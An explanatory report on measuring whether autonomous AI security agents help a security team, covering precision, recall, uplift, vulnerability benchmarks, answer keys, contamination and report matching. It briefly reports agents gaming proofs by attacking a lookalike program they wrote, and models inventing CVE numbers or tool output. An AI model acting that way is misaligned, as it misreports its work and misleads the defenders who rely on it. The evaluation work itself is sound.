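# Measuring whether an autonomous security agent helps a security team: coverage, false positives, speed and human effort

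## What a security agent does and what counts as uplift

An autonomous security agent is an AI system that searches computer systems or code for exploitable weaknesses and reports what it finds. It consists of a language model and a scaffold, the software around the model that lets it plan, use tools and act over many steps. Security specialists began trying language models on this work soon after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and the results were modest at first, as Happe, Cito and Wachter recount in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026). By March 2026, Amazon's cloud division was selling such an agent as a service.

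A security team considering whether to buy or build an autonomous security agent wants to know if the agent would make it better off. That depends on how much the agent finds, how many of its reports are wrong, how fast it works and how much human labour it needs. A team can measure all four, but only if it first defines a few terms.

### The vocabulary of a security test

A vulnerability is a weakness that somebody could exploit. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, collects more than a dozen definitions of the term, and most of them cover procedures and controls as well as software. An online shop has a vulnerability if it lets any customer see another customer's invoices. A help desk has one if it resets passwords without checking who is calling, but an agent that only reads source code would never find it.

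In a penetration test, people try to get past a system's defences with the owner's permission. A penetration tester usually explores the system by hand and exploits any weaknesses to show that they are real, whereas an automated vulnerability assessment only lists them. Testers also look for combinations of vulnerabilities that together give more access than any single one would, as one of the definitions in NIST's entry for *penetration testing* mentions.

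Three of the seven definitions in that entry add that the assessors work "under specific constraints". Those constraints are the scope, meaning the systems, accounts and actions that the owner has authorised for the test. Scope keeps the test legal and also affects the count, because a real flaw outside the scope earns no credit. Scope is closely tied to the threat model, a description of the attackers a system has to withstand and what they can already do. CNCF, the foundation behind Kubernetes and other open-source infrastructure software, gave an example in its 2026 advice to maintainers. If a program already requires full administrator rights, a report that its user can take privileged actions does not describe a vulnerability.

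A proof of concept is code that shows an attacker can exploit the flaw. For the online shop, it might use two test accounts and fetch one account's invoice while logged in as the other. Maintainers rely on it to distinguish code that is vulnerable now from code that might be vulnerable in theory. A bad proof of concept is of little use to them. CNCF's contributors have seen some that do not compile, and others in which the model wrote a program resembling the target and then attacked that program instead of the target.

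The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is a public scheme that rates the severity of a vulnerability from 0 to 10. In the current version, scores from 0.1 to 3.9 are low, 4.0 to 6.9 medium, 7.0 to 8.9 high, and 9.0 to 10.0 critical. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) warns on its *Vulnerability Metrics* page that CVSS does not measure risk. NVD scores only the innate characteristics of a flaw and leaves out its effect on a particular organisation, so a critical flaw on an isolated test machine may matter less than a medium one on a system that gives access to customer records. A high score can also reflect missing information, because NVD staff assume the worst and rate a vulnerability 10.0 when it is published without details.

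MITRE's *About CWE* describes the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) as a community-developed list of software and hardware weaknesses that can become vulnerabilities. For example, SQL injection, in which text from a user ends up as part of a database command, is CWE-89. OpenSSF's *Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE)* explains that a CWE number identifies a type of flaw, while the better-known CVE number identifies one publicly known flaw in one product. An agent that finds twelve vulnerabilities may have found anywhere from one to twelve types of flaw.

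Triage is the human work of checking a report, judging its severity and deciding what to do with it. It is the second of four stages that CNCF distinguishes: scanning, triage, developing a fix, and installation of the fix by users. Triage should give a team a clear explanation of the flaw, a proof of concept and a severity rating. CNCF's contributors estimate that evaluating one report takes anywhere from hours to days, including reports that come to nothing.

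### How an agent works through a target

Older security tools mostly follow their configuration. A scanner compares a system with a list of known signatures and gives much the same output each time. An agent chooses each action based on the result of the last one, and its choices vary even when the target hasn't changed. Testers therefore use the term "run" for one complete execution of the agent on one target from a clean start, and they expect two runs to differ.

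Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Agentic Security*, break the work of an agent into a loop of eight stages. Applied to a security test, the loop goes roughly like this:

1. Perception: the agent reads the task and the rules of the test.
2. Retrieval: it looks up stored notes or reference material.
3. Reasoning: it forms a judgement, for instance that the invoice page may not check who is asking.
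4. Planning: it splits the job into smaller tasks.
5. Action selection: it picks a tool or a command.
6. Execution: it runs the command against the target.
7. Observation: it reads the reply.
8. Reflection: it reviews its own output or reasoning before it settles on a result.

Stages five to seven may repeat many times within one plan. Simple agents skip planning and reflection, and an agent without reflection would probably file more reports that prove false when checked. The agent's outward behavior follows the usual course of a penetration test. It gathers information, scans, looks for vulnerabilities and tries to exploit them. An attacker would then secure lasting access and steal data, but in a test the scope determines how far the agent may go with these steps.

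Agents also differ in how much they may do alone. Shahriar and colleagues use four levels: recommendations only (level 0), a copilot for a human operator (level 1), independent work with approval at critical points (level 2), and planning and execution from end to end with little or no human involvement (level 3). The level describes the system's authority, and the same model can power both a level 1 copilot and a level 3 agent. Even at level 3, people sometimes intervene, meaning they do something during a run that keeps the agent from stopping, straying or doing worse. An agent that needed ten interventions was less autonomous than its level suggests.

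A security agent's input and output can be very simple. In *From Controlled to the Wild*, Conde, Mendes and colleagues (2026) tested three agent systems on deliberately vulnerable web applications. Each run began with a fresh installation. The agent was told only the target's web address and instructed to find and exploit every vulnerability. One of the systems, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, had to write a file listing each finding with a title, a description, the steps to reproduce it and the time of discovery. Another, PentAGI, produced a single long document, which the researchers had to split into separate claims using other models before they could score it.

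Each such claim is a report, meaning a single assertion by the agent that a vulnerability exists, before anyone has checked it. In a vendor's announcement, it is easy to mistake reports for vulnerabilities.

### Scoring reports against an answer key

A team can measure how good the agent's reports are by running the agent on a target whose vulnerabilities the team already knows. The team then checks the reports against the list of those vulnerabilities, which is called the ground truth.

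Suppose the answer key for a test target has 40 entries. In one run, the agent files 60 reports. Of these, 24 match distinct entries in the key, 6 repeat a vulnerability the agent already reported, and 30 match no entry.

| Outcome | Meaning | Number in the example |
|---|---|---|
| True positive (confirmed finding) | The report describes a real, distinct vulnerability within scope | 24 |
| False positive (false report) | The report describes no real vulnerability within scope | 30 |
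| Duplicate | The report repeats a vulnerability that the agent has already reported | 6 |
| False negative (miss) | The answer key lists a vulnerability that no report describes | 16 |

The first three rows add up to the 60 reports. The misses are counted from the 40 entries instead. The agent found 24 of them and missed 16.

Recall is the share of the answer key that the agent found:

recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives) = 24 / (24 + 16) = 24/40 = 60%

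Precision is the share of its reports that were right, leaving duplicates aside:

precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives) = 24 / (24 + 30) = 24/54 ≈ 44%

Conde and colleagues use the same formulas and count duplicates separately. A duplicate describes something real, so it is not a false report, but it adds nothing to what the team knows.

These figures are provisional. The 30 reports that match nothing in the answer key count as false for now, but nobody has reviewed them yet, and on a realistic target some may describe real vulnerabilities missing from the key. Conde and colleagues therefore have experts periodically review unmatched reports and correct the key.

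Precision and recall are each easy to raise at the expense of the other. An agent that filed one correct report on this target and stopped would have a precision of 100% and a recall of 2.5%. One that filed a report about every page and function would miss little but overwhelm the team with false reports. Real agents fall between these extremes. Conde and colleagues compared two agents running the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found that Claude Code recovered more of the known vulnerabilities, while the open-source agent Strix filed fewer false reports. Which is preferable depends on how much harm a missed vulnerability or a false report would do to a particular team.

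Unlike the same table in medicine, this one has no cell for true negatives. A medical test's true negatives are the healthy people it correctly cleared, but there is no sensible way to count the vulnerabilities that a system does not have. The medical "false positive rate" divides by the number of healthy people, so it has no direct counterpart here. When a vendor quotes a false positive rate for an agent, it is worth asking what the denominator was. If it was the number of reports after removing duplicates, the rate is one minus precision, or 56% in the example.

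### Uplift is a difference

Precision and recall describe the agent. The team's question is about the team. In May 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to settle their aim first and then to consider whether an AI model is the right tool for it, according to Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities*. To judge whether it is, a team needs something to compare the agent with. Uplift is that comparison:

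uplift = the team's result with the agent − the same team's result without it, for the same scope and effort

The result may be the number of confirmed findings, the number of flaws the team fixed, or something else, as long as the same measure is used with and without the agent. One option is net value, which is the value of the confirmed findings minus the cost of running the agent, supervising it and triaging its reports. An agent can have positive net value but no uplift if the team would have done equally well with its old methods.

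The term "uplift" comes from experiments on people. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, describe studies that measure how AI changes human performance relative to a status quo, typically by giving a randomly chosen half of the participants access to it. They also call the term a misnomer, because some of these studies find no improvement. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label because it presupposes a gain, and uses "treatment effect" instead, which can be positive or negative. The objection is fair, but "uplift" is now established, and it does no harm as long as readers understand that uplift can be zero or negative.

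A more serious source of confusion is that "uplift" has two uses. In this report it means help to a security team. In research on AI risks it often means help to an attacker, and seven of the sixteen studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees dealt at least partly with such misuse. The methods are similar. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), for example, also compared people with and without AI access. But a large effect is bad news when the people being helped are attackers. The participants also differ, so a result about novices attempting an attack is a poor guide to what an experienced security team would gain.

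Benchmark scores do not measure uplift in either sense. A benchmark scores an agent on a fixed set of tasks, usually with no human team involved, so there is no team result to compare the score with. *When AI leaves the lab*, a UK case study published by the Government Cyber Coordination Centre in June 2026, notes that a high score does not necessarily translate into finding and fixing real vulnerabilities. A contest between agents and professionals, like the one in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025), also does not show how well the professionals would do with an agent's help.

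Many security benchmarks are also narrower than the job. They borrow the format of "capture the flag" competitions, in which the agent passes if it obtains a hidden piece of text. Happe and colleagues note that XBOW, a company that sells a penetration-testing agent, reported success rates as high as 84.62% on its own benchmarks. Conde and colleagues took one challenge from XBOW's public benchmark and had security researchers list its vulnerabilities. The researchers found 20. Under the original scoring, an agent that obtained the flag would get a perfect result even if it reported none of the other vulnerabilities.

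A raw count of reports is a worse measure, because false or unimportant reports raise it. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes an example. AISI engineers used AI models to test a staging copy of their own research platform in three ways. A coding agent reviewed the source code, an autonomous agent probed the running system with an ordinary researcher's access, and a security researcher steered a model and approved each action. Source code review was the easiest method to start and produced the most reports labelled "high" or "critical", but it ended up taking the most human time. When an experienced engineer went through those reports, many were less serious than the model had rated them or not exploitable in practice, and some described deliberate design choices.

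The other two methods both uncovered a misconfiguration that let an ordinary user reach other people's data through a chain of five steps. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. For a team considering an agent, this judgement about uplift is the most useful kind of evidence from the exercise, but no second team searched without AI to test it.

In the worked example, too, the agent's uplift can vary while its recall stays at 60% and its precision at 44%. Suppose the team relies on the agent alone and ends up with its 24 confirmed findings. If the team would have found nothing by itself, the uplift is 24. If its usual methods would have found 24 vulnerabilities anyway, the uplift is zero. If the team could have found 30 by hand in the hours it spent checking the agent's 60 reports, the uplift is minus 6.

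## Building a test target with known vulnerabilities

To score an agent against an answer key, a team needs a target with known vulnerabilities. The team can plant flaws itself, install old software with published flaws, download a deliberately vulnerable application, build a replica of a real network, or use a live system. Each option trades realism against certainty about which vulnerabilities exist.

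### Five kinds of target

Planting vulnerabilities in working software and recording where they are gives the most certain answer key. The key is exact for every planted flaw, and no write-up of those flaws exists online. The organisers of the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, did this with open-source projects. However, planted flaws reflect what the person planting them thought of, and real mistakes are often odder. In *SoK*, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) rated the published evidence on AI vulnerability research. They count results on targets with planted flaws as benchmark evidence only and draw their conclusions from real software.

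Capture-the-flag puzzles contain planted flaws, because the puzzle's author designs the weakness and the route to it. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) is an early and widely used benchmark of 40 such puzzles.

Historical flaws are real mistakes that somebody found and fixed, usually with a CVE number. The team installs the old version, and the fix shows what was wrong with it. Three benchmarks work like this:

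- Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *CyberGym*, gathered 1,507 flaws from 188 projects. Their source was OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds random inputs to open-source programs to see what breaks.
- Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2025), in *CVE-Bench*, took 40 flaws in web applications, all with a CVSS score of at least 9.0.
- Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *BountyBench*, used 40 flaws in 25 systems. Organisations had paid outside researchers between $10 and $30,485 for each one.

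These targets take a lot of work to build. Zhu and colleagues typically spent 5 to 24 person-hours on each flaw, setting up the application and reproducing the attack. The BountyBench team found that the original bug reports often left out steps. The choice of flaws also limits what a team can learn from such a target. Zhu and colleagues dropped every flaw they could not reproduce, and CyberGym covers only memory errors, mostly in C and C++ programs, because automatic tools detect those reliably. A team that runs an online shop would learn little from CyberGym about whether an agent can spot a missing permission check.

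Deliberately vulnerable applications contain many flaws, which makes them useful for measuring recall. The three that Conde and colleagues used have 108 known vulnerabilities in total, 60 of them in a mock bank. Few real applications have that many, so an agent that guesses freely will be right more often on these targets than on real applications. Most of these targets were also written for teaching, and their flaws are publicly documented.

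Replicas of networks, often called cyber ranges, test whether an agent can get from one machine to another. They are fairly rare in the research literature. Happe and Cito (2025), in *Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security*, reviewed 18 prototypes and found that all but two of the papers used single hosts as targets. Builders can plant a route through a range or leave it without one, and the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a range of each kind. The older one, The Last Ones, has a planted route and simulates a small, weakly defended company network. Zero Energy has stronger controls, and its builders deliberately left no way in. That is closer to a real engagement, but the builders had no list of the routes an agent might find.

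A replica can also contain mistakes. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that a set-up error in Zero Energy gave the model a head start. It also reports that no security team was watching the network, though one might be at a real company.

Some targets fall between these types. *PentestEval* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) rebuilds 12 environments from reports of real incidents, adds further weaknesses, and includes a zero-day, a vulnerability with no public documentation, in one of them. *Shell or Nothing* (Mai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents TermiBench, with 30 historical flaws on 510 hosts, most of which also run ordinary services. *PACEbench* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) mixes vulnerable machines with fully patched ones and puts some targets behind a firewall.

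Live systems are the most realistic targets, but nobody has a complete list of their vulnerabilities. Experts can measure an agent's precision by checking each report, but they can't measure its recall without knowing what it missed. Lbath and colleagues chose precision as their measure of correctness for this reason. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic gave to selected partners in April 2026, found one low-severity vulnerability and produced four false positives in curl, a heavily audited library for transferring data. The model may have missed many vulnerabilities, or curl may have had almost none left to find, since its maintainers had reportedly used several AI scanners already. The results are consistent with both explanations.

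A team that wants both realism and a usable recall figure will probably need two targets. One could be an application with many vulnerabilities and a carefully prepared list of them, and the other a staging copy of the team's own system with a few flaws planted in it.

### What counts as success

The seven benchmarks differ as much in their success tests as in their targets.

| Benchmark | Target | The agent succeeds if |
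|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 40 competition puzzles | it submits the hidden flag |
| PACEbench | Single hosts and small networks, some with patched machines or firewalls | it submits a freshly generated flag in at least one of five attempts |
| TermiBench | 510 hosts with one vulnerable service each | it obtains a shell on the host |
| CyberGym | 1,507 historical memory flaws | its input crashes the old version of the program but not the patched one |
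| BountyBench, detection task | 25 real systems | its attack works on the current version and fails on at least one patched version, or it breaks a set condition such as the server staying up |
| CVE-Bench | 40 web applications | it achieves any one of eight set outcomes, such as logging in as the administrator |
| PentestEval, stage tests | 12 rebuilt scenarios | its output at each stage scores well, either against the experts' answers or when the attack code is run |

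A flag, which is a piece of text hidden in the target, is the easiest test to grade. The agent can normally get the text only by breaking in, so a program can do the grading. Liu and colleagues generate the flag dynamically, which stops an agent from passing with a made-up flag.

A captured flag doesn't show how the agent got in, as the BountyBench team points out. It also doesn't show what else the agent found or missed. For example, Conde and colleagues annotated 20 vulnerabilities in the XBOW challenge. Designers of such puzzles introduce some vulnerabilities by accident, but these would still belong in a penetration tester's report. Agents, even those that reported little overall, also filed many false reports on the XBOW challenge, and flag scoring would have missed these.

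A shell is a command line on the target machine. Obtaining one proves serious access, and Mai and colleagues also check whether it has full administrator rights. The test only works for flaws that let an attacker run code, so they chose 30 flaws of that kind. It would miss a flaw that lets an online shop's customers read each other's invoices, even though that flaw matters to the shop's owner.

A grader can check whether an agent has triggered a particular flaw by running the agent's input on the program before and after the fix. CyberGym does this with copies that contain sanitizers, which are built-in checks that stop the program when it misuses memory. If only the old version crashes, the input triggers the flaw that the fix removed. If neither crashes, the agent has not demonstrated a flaw. If both crash, either the agent has triggered a different flaw or the fix was incomplete. CyberGym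 gives no credit for this last result, but Wang and colleagues investigated such cases and found about ten previously unknown vulnerabilities.

BountyBench extended the method beyond crashes. One of its targets, the Lunary platform, let users delete other people's projects. An agent passed because its attack deleted such a project on the unpatched version but failed on the patched version, which added a permission check. The method requires someone to write or verify a working patch for every flaw in the answer key. An agent that found a real flaw with no patched version would usually get no credit.

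CVE-Bench is looser and counts any of eight outcomes as success, whichever weakness the agent used, so its grader has to detect each outcome correctly. Later auditing found problems with the original design, so *CyberEvolver* (2026) uses version 2.1.0. Version 2.0 fixed validity problems, and version 2.1.0 replaced the criterion of uploading an arbitrary file with running code on the server.

PentestEval shows where an agent goes wrong. For the stage in which a model lists possible weaknesses, Yang and colleagues compare its list with the experts' list using the Jaccard similarity, the number of items on both lists divided by the number on either. If the model lists 10 weaknesses, the experts list 12 and 6 appear on both, the similarity is 6 / (10 + 12 − 6) = 0.375. The nine models they tested averaged 0.29. This measure gives a model no credit for a real weakness that the experts overlooked.

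An agent's score also depends on how many attempts it gets. If each attempt has an independent 20% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in five attempts is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. A team comparing two published scores should check that both are based on the same number of attempts.

### Where the benchmarks stand in late 2026

Scores from 2025 and earlier are now mostly outdated. In the CVE-Bench paper of March 2025, the best agents exploited 13% of the flaws when given a description of each flaw and five attempts. By February 2026, OpenAI was reporting 90% for GPT-5.3-Codex on version 1.0 of the benchmark, according to *CyberEvolver*. OpenAI ran 34 of the 40 tasks and, as Epoch AI notes, did not give the model a description of the flaw.

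Scores on CyberGym also rose quickly. In 2025, the best agents reproduced about a fifth of its flaws. In June 2026, Epoch AI judged that Mythos Preview "essentially saturates" both CyberGym and Cybench, meaning scores were so close to the achievable maximum that the benchmarks could hardly separate strong models any more. For CyberGym, that maximum is below 100% because roughly 5% of the descriptions are too vague to identify the flaw, according to Epoch AI.

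Models are starting to solve the harder ranges too. The AI Security Institute reported on December 1, 2026 that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in every completed run, while an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. The institute tested all three with their cyber safeguards disabled, so a team using the public versions may get different results.

The other benchmarks' published results are hard to apply to current agents because they come from older models. Yang and colleagues revised PentestEval in August 2026, but their end-to-end tests used GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The best automated system succeeded 31% of the time. PACEbench's first results came from models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and none got past its firewalls.

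Most of these benchmarks measure how well an agent exploits a flaw, often one that the test describes to it. For a security team, this is a bigger problem than old scores. CyberGym's main task supplies a description of the flaw. In BountyBench, the best agent in 2025 exploited 67.5% of the flaws when given the details, while the best detection rate without them was 12.5%, with three attempts allowed in both cases. Epoch AI wrote in June 2026 that no unsaturated benchmark measured how well models find vulnerabilities in source code. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), a successor to CyberGym released the same month, covers discovery, proof and repair, with 920 flaws from 139 projects.

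### Writing the answer key

Even with a good target, a badly written key will distort the result. Conde and colleagues store each vulnerability as a separate entry with fields such as a name, a category and a description, and they warn against making entries too vague or too specific. For the online shop, "broken access control" would be too vague, because it would fit the invoice flaw but also a report about a different page. An entry that read "logging in as customer A and changing the invoice number in the address bar returns customer B's invoice" would be too specific. An agent might reach the same flaw through the shop's mobile app, and a strict reader of the key would then mark a correct report as wrong.

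A better entry gives the location, the missing protection and the consequence: "The invoice function does not check that the customer owns the requested invoice, so any customer can read any invoice." The method of discovery can go in a separate notes field.

The team must also decide what counts as one vulnerability. If the same faulty function serves three pages, listing it three times would let the agent score three times for one finding. Wang and colleagues removed CyberGym cases that shared a fix and cases where one fix covered several issues. One entry per fix is a reasonable rule for other targets too, though some flaws will not fit it neatly. The team should settle the scope and the lowest severity that counts before the first run, since changing them afterwards can favour one agent.

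Several people should write the answer key independently. For PentestEval, three experienced testers attacked each scenario without talking to one another, and a panel of five then retested and merged their solutions. Before the merge, the three agreed closely, with Krippendorff's alpha (a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect) above 0.85 for every stage. This is good evidence that they understood the task in the same way, but weaker evidence that they found everything, because people with similar training may overlook the same things.

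No key for a realistic target is complete. Software that people use may contain flaws that nobody has found, and CyberGym found such flaws by accident, even in programs that Google's tools test continuously. Missing entries affect precision and recall differently. In the earlier example, an agent filed 60 reports against a key of 40 entries, with 24 confirmed findings, 30 unmatched reports and 6 duplicates. Suppose the target has 50 vulnerabilities, ten of which are missing from the key.

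- If six of the unmatched reports describe missing vulnerabilities, the agent has 30 confirmed findings and 24 false reports. Its precision is 30/54, or 56% instead of 44%. Its recall is 30/50, which happens to be 60% as before.
- If none of them do, precision stays at 44%, but true recall is only 24/50, or 48%.

Reviewing unmatched reports would reveal vulnerabilities that the key omits only if the agent reported them, because a vulnerability the agent missed leaves no report to review. Recall against a key is therefore best described as recall of the known vulnerabilities.

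Expert review can also bias the answer key. If a team reviews only one agent's unmatched reports, it adds vulnerabilities to the key only where that agent looks, which puts agents that look elsewhere at a disadvantage. It is fairer to review the reports of every agent under comparison and then rescore all the agents against the updated key, as Conde and colleagues recommend.

### When the model has seen the answers

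Contamination means that the model's training data includes the target or material about it, such as the source code, the fix or a write-up. The agent can then recall the vulnerabilities instead of searching for them. An agent with internet access may also look them up during the run. In both cases, the score overstates what the agent would find in a system that nobody has written about.

Public targets are especially at risk of appearing in a model's training data, because anything a researcher can download for the answer key may also have been used for training. Happe and Cito found that many testbeds reuse machines from security training platforms, and that some researchers worked out the attack steps from published walkthroughs. The same concern applies to the recall figures of Conde and colleagues, who started their answer keys from flaws disclosed in the applications' own repositories.

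It is uncertain how much having seen a flaw in training helps a model find it. Wang and colleagues added 139 newer flaws to CyberGym, partly to check for contamination, and saw no strong effect with the models of 2025. All of CyberGym's flaws were public by April 2025, so a model trained in 2026 could have seen every one. Endor Labs' *Claude Code with Fable 5.2 scores 36.9% SecPass and 64.8% FuncPass* describes a more worrying result from November 2026. The company, which sells code security tools, removed 63 of the model's solutions because the model had recalled the original project's fix from training. Those were coding tasks rather than searches for vulnerabilities, but the fixes for historical flaws are also public.

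The first of three main remedies is to use flaws that became public after the model's training data ends. This works only until a newer model is released, whose training data may include those flaws.

Another option is to keep the target private. BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* reports results on 100 private web and API targets built from its makers' own security research. As of November 25, 2026, the leading model, Claude Opus 5, had solved 22 of them. Contamination may explain some of the gap between this 22% and near-perfect scores on Cybench, but other differences probably contribute. BB Arena counts a target as solved only when the agent proves all four steps of an attack, with no hints or source code, and the two benchmarks tested different models. BB Arena also sells targets for training AI models, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.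 Outsiders cannot check a private target for mistakes, and a team's own target stays private only if the model's provider does not train on the team's sessions.

The third remedy is to alter a public target. The team can rename its parts, repair some of the documented flaws and plant new ones elsewhere. If the agent confidently reports a repaired flaw, it is probably repeating what it learned about the original. An agent that finds the remaining documented flaws but few of the new ones may also be relying on what it learned, provided the new ones are about as difficult to find.

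### Clean controls

A repaired flaw is one example of a clean control, a part of the target where the agent should report nothing. Older capture-the-flag tests have no clean controls. The agent can assume that the machine is vulnerable and only has to work out how, which Liu and colleagues call a "presumption of guilt". A team therefore cannot use these tests to measure how often the agent would raise false alarms on a sound system.

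PACEbench includes fully patched copies of common applications such as WordPress. In TermiBench, 480 of the 510 hosts run one, three, five or seven harmless services alongside the vulnerable one. These controls make the search harder, but neither benchmark deducts points when an agent falsely reports a vulnerability in them, so a team that adopts this design has to count those false reports itself.

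Testers of older security tools did build false alarms into the score. The OWASP Benchmark, a free test suite from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, consists of thousands of small Java test cases. Some contain a real flaw, and others look vulnerable but are safe. Its score is

score = detection rate − false alarm rate

where the detection rate is the share of flawed cases that the tool reports, and the false alarm rate is the share of safe cases that it reports. A tool that flags everything gets 100% − 100% = 0, and so does a tool that flags nothing.

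A team can copy this by choosing a set of pages or machines in advance. Suppose 20 pages have a known flaw and 20 are clean, and the agent reports 15 of the flawed pages and 6 of the clean ones. Its detection rate is 75%, its false alarm rate is 30%, and its score, the difference between the two, is 45 points. The team couldn't calculate the false alarm rate without knowing how many pages were clean.

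The controls also help predict how the agent would do on software with fewer flaws. In this test its precision is 15/21, or 71%. If it reported flawed and clean pages at the same rates on a real system with 4 flawed pages and 200 clean ones, it would report about 3 of the flawed pages and 60 of the clean ones, and its precision would drop to about 5%. The rates may not stay the same on a real system, but a drop in precision is hard to avoid when flaws are rare.

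Even a fully patched control application can contain an undiscovered vulnerability, so someone should check any report about a control before counting it as a false alarm, especially if the report includes a working proof of concept.

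## Deciding which reports are true, false or duplicate

After an agent has run, someone has to match each report to an entry in the answer key, if there is one. The wording is rarely enough to decide. For example, the entry for the online shop might be that the invoice function does not check ownership, while the agent reports that the billing page leaks customer data. In May 2026 Conde and colleagues published a protocol in which a language model does most of the comparison and human experts review the reports it cannot match.

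### Matching reports to the key

The protocol has five steps:

1. Researchers write the key as a structured file with one entry per vulnerability.
2. A language model compares every report with every entry and links each pair that may describe the same vulnerability.
3. An algorithm turns these links into a one-to-one assignment.
4. Experts review the reports that match no entry and add any real vulnerabilities to the key.
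5. A program rescores all the runs against the corrected key.

The model may link one report to several entries, since a vague report can fit more than one, and it may link several reports to one entry. Conde and colleagues keep all these links at first so that they do not discard a correct match too early. The assignment then decides what counts. Suppose the shop's key has an entry A, that any customer can read any invoice, and an entry B, that any customer can read any delivery address. The agent files four reports:

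| Report | Linked entries | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Customers can see each other's data | A and B | True positive, assigned to B |
| 2. The invoice page shows other customers' invoices | A | True positive, assigned to A |
| 3. The mobile app shows other customers' invoices | A | Duplicate |
| 4. The login form allows SQL injection | None | False positive, pending review |

The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for finding the best overall pairing of items, considers all the links together. Here it maximizes the number of pairs, so it assigns report 1 to entry B. Only one of reports 2 and 3 can then be assigned to entry A, and the other is the duplicate. A program that went down the list in order might assign report 1 to A and leave report 2 without a match.

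This method counts ambiguous reports in the agent's favor, so Report 1 earns credit for the address flaw even if the agent saw only an invoice. A team could limit this by requiring every report to name a location. Duplicates also need a second look because, as Conde and colleagues point out, two reports that share one vague entry may describe different vulnerabilities.

Expert review changes the score in the worked example. The agent filed 60 reports, and 30 of them matched none of the 40 entries in the key. Suppose the experts find that 5 of those 30 describe real, distinct vulnerabilities missing from the key.

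| | Before review | After review |
|---|---|---|
| Entries in the key | 40 | 45 |
| Confirmed findings | 24 | 29 |
| False reports | 30 | 25 |
| Duplicates | 6 | 6 |
| Misses | 16 | 16 |
| Precision | 24/54 = 44% | 29/54 = 54% |
| Recall | 24/40 = 60% | 29/45 = 64% |

Both figures rise for this agent. Recall would fall from 60% to 53% (24/45) for another agent that also found 24 of the original entries but none of the five new ones.

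Experts can disagree as well. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *Sifting the Noise*, had two people with at least six years of programming experience independently label 50 alerts from a code scanner. They disagreed on seven and settled those by discussion.

Under the protocol, experts review unmatched reports and entries that keep matching several reports. If the model wrongly links a false report to an entry, the report may count as a confirmed finding without anyone looking at it again. Checking a random sample of the matched reports would show how often this happens.

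### How far to trust the matching

Conde and colleagues tested the matching on 50 reports that security researchers had already triaged. Half were true positives for different entries, and half were false. The team tried four inexpensive models because the cost grows with the number of pairs of reports and entries, and the worked example, with 60 reports and 40 entries, requires 2,400 comparisons. They chose GPT 5.4 Mini, which on average mislabeled about one of the 50 reports, calling a true positive a duplicate.

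One error in 50 is a good result, but the sample is small enough that the true error rate could still be about 10%. The researchers also selected the 50 from a larger set, which may have left out awkward cases. Since none of the 50 was a duplicate, the check does not measure how well the method recognises duplicates.

Five of the six authors work for Ethiack, a Portuguese company that sells automated penetration testing, so their employer has an interest in which measures buyers adopt. They did not enter an Ethiack product in the comparison, and they released their keys and code, so others can repeat the scoring.

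### What the three agents scored

Conde and colleagues ran each agent three times on each of three targets, which have 108 listed vulnerabilities between them. These are the averages per run for the four best configurations:

| Agent and model | Precision | Recall compared with Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81% | – |
| PentAGI, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 2 points lower |
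| PentAGI, GPT-5.4 | 82% | 15 points lower |
| Strix, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95% | 19 points lower |

Excluding duplicates, a team would have to filter out about 19 false reports in every 100 from Claude Code and about 5 in every 100 from Strix. Strix produces fewer false reports partly because it reports less overall. No configuration found every known vulnerability in a single run.

To rank agents with such different habits, Conde and colleagues combine precision and recall into an F-score:

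F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F0.5 = 1.25 × precision × recall / (0.25 × precision + recall)

F1 weights precision and recall equally, and F0.5 gives more weight to precision. After review, the agent in the worked example has an F1 of 59% and an F0.5 of 56%. Claude Code beat Strix by 17 points on F1 but by only 8 on F0.5. With three runs per configuration, the smaller gap could be due to chance. Conde and colleagues also suggest setting a minimum precision and comparing recall among the agents that reach it. Of these four, only Strix with Sonnet would meet a minimum of 95%.

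They also calculate a severity score, in which a confirmed finding earns 3, 15, 30 or 50 points depending on whether CVSS rates it low, medium, high or critical, so one critical flaw counts as much as about 17 low ones. PentAGI had the highest severity score but also filed the most false reports. A team that mainly fears a serious breach might accept the extra false reports in return for the higher severity score.

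### Ways a report can be wrong

Some false reports describe things that do not exist. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (Ding, Dong and colleagues, 2026) surveys research in which models made up functions, CVE numbers and paths through a program. Agents can also misread or invent a tool's output, and the report then looks as if a tool had verified the finding. A model may also report an old flaw as new after the developers have quietly fixed it. If nobody published the original flaw, searching public databases will not expose such a report, but testing the current version should.

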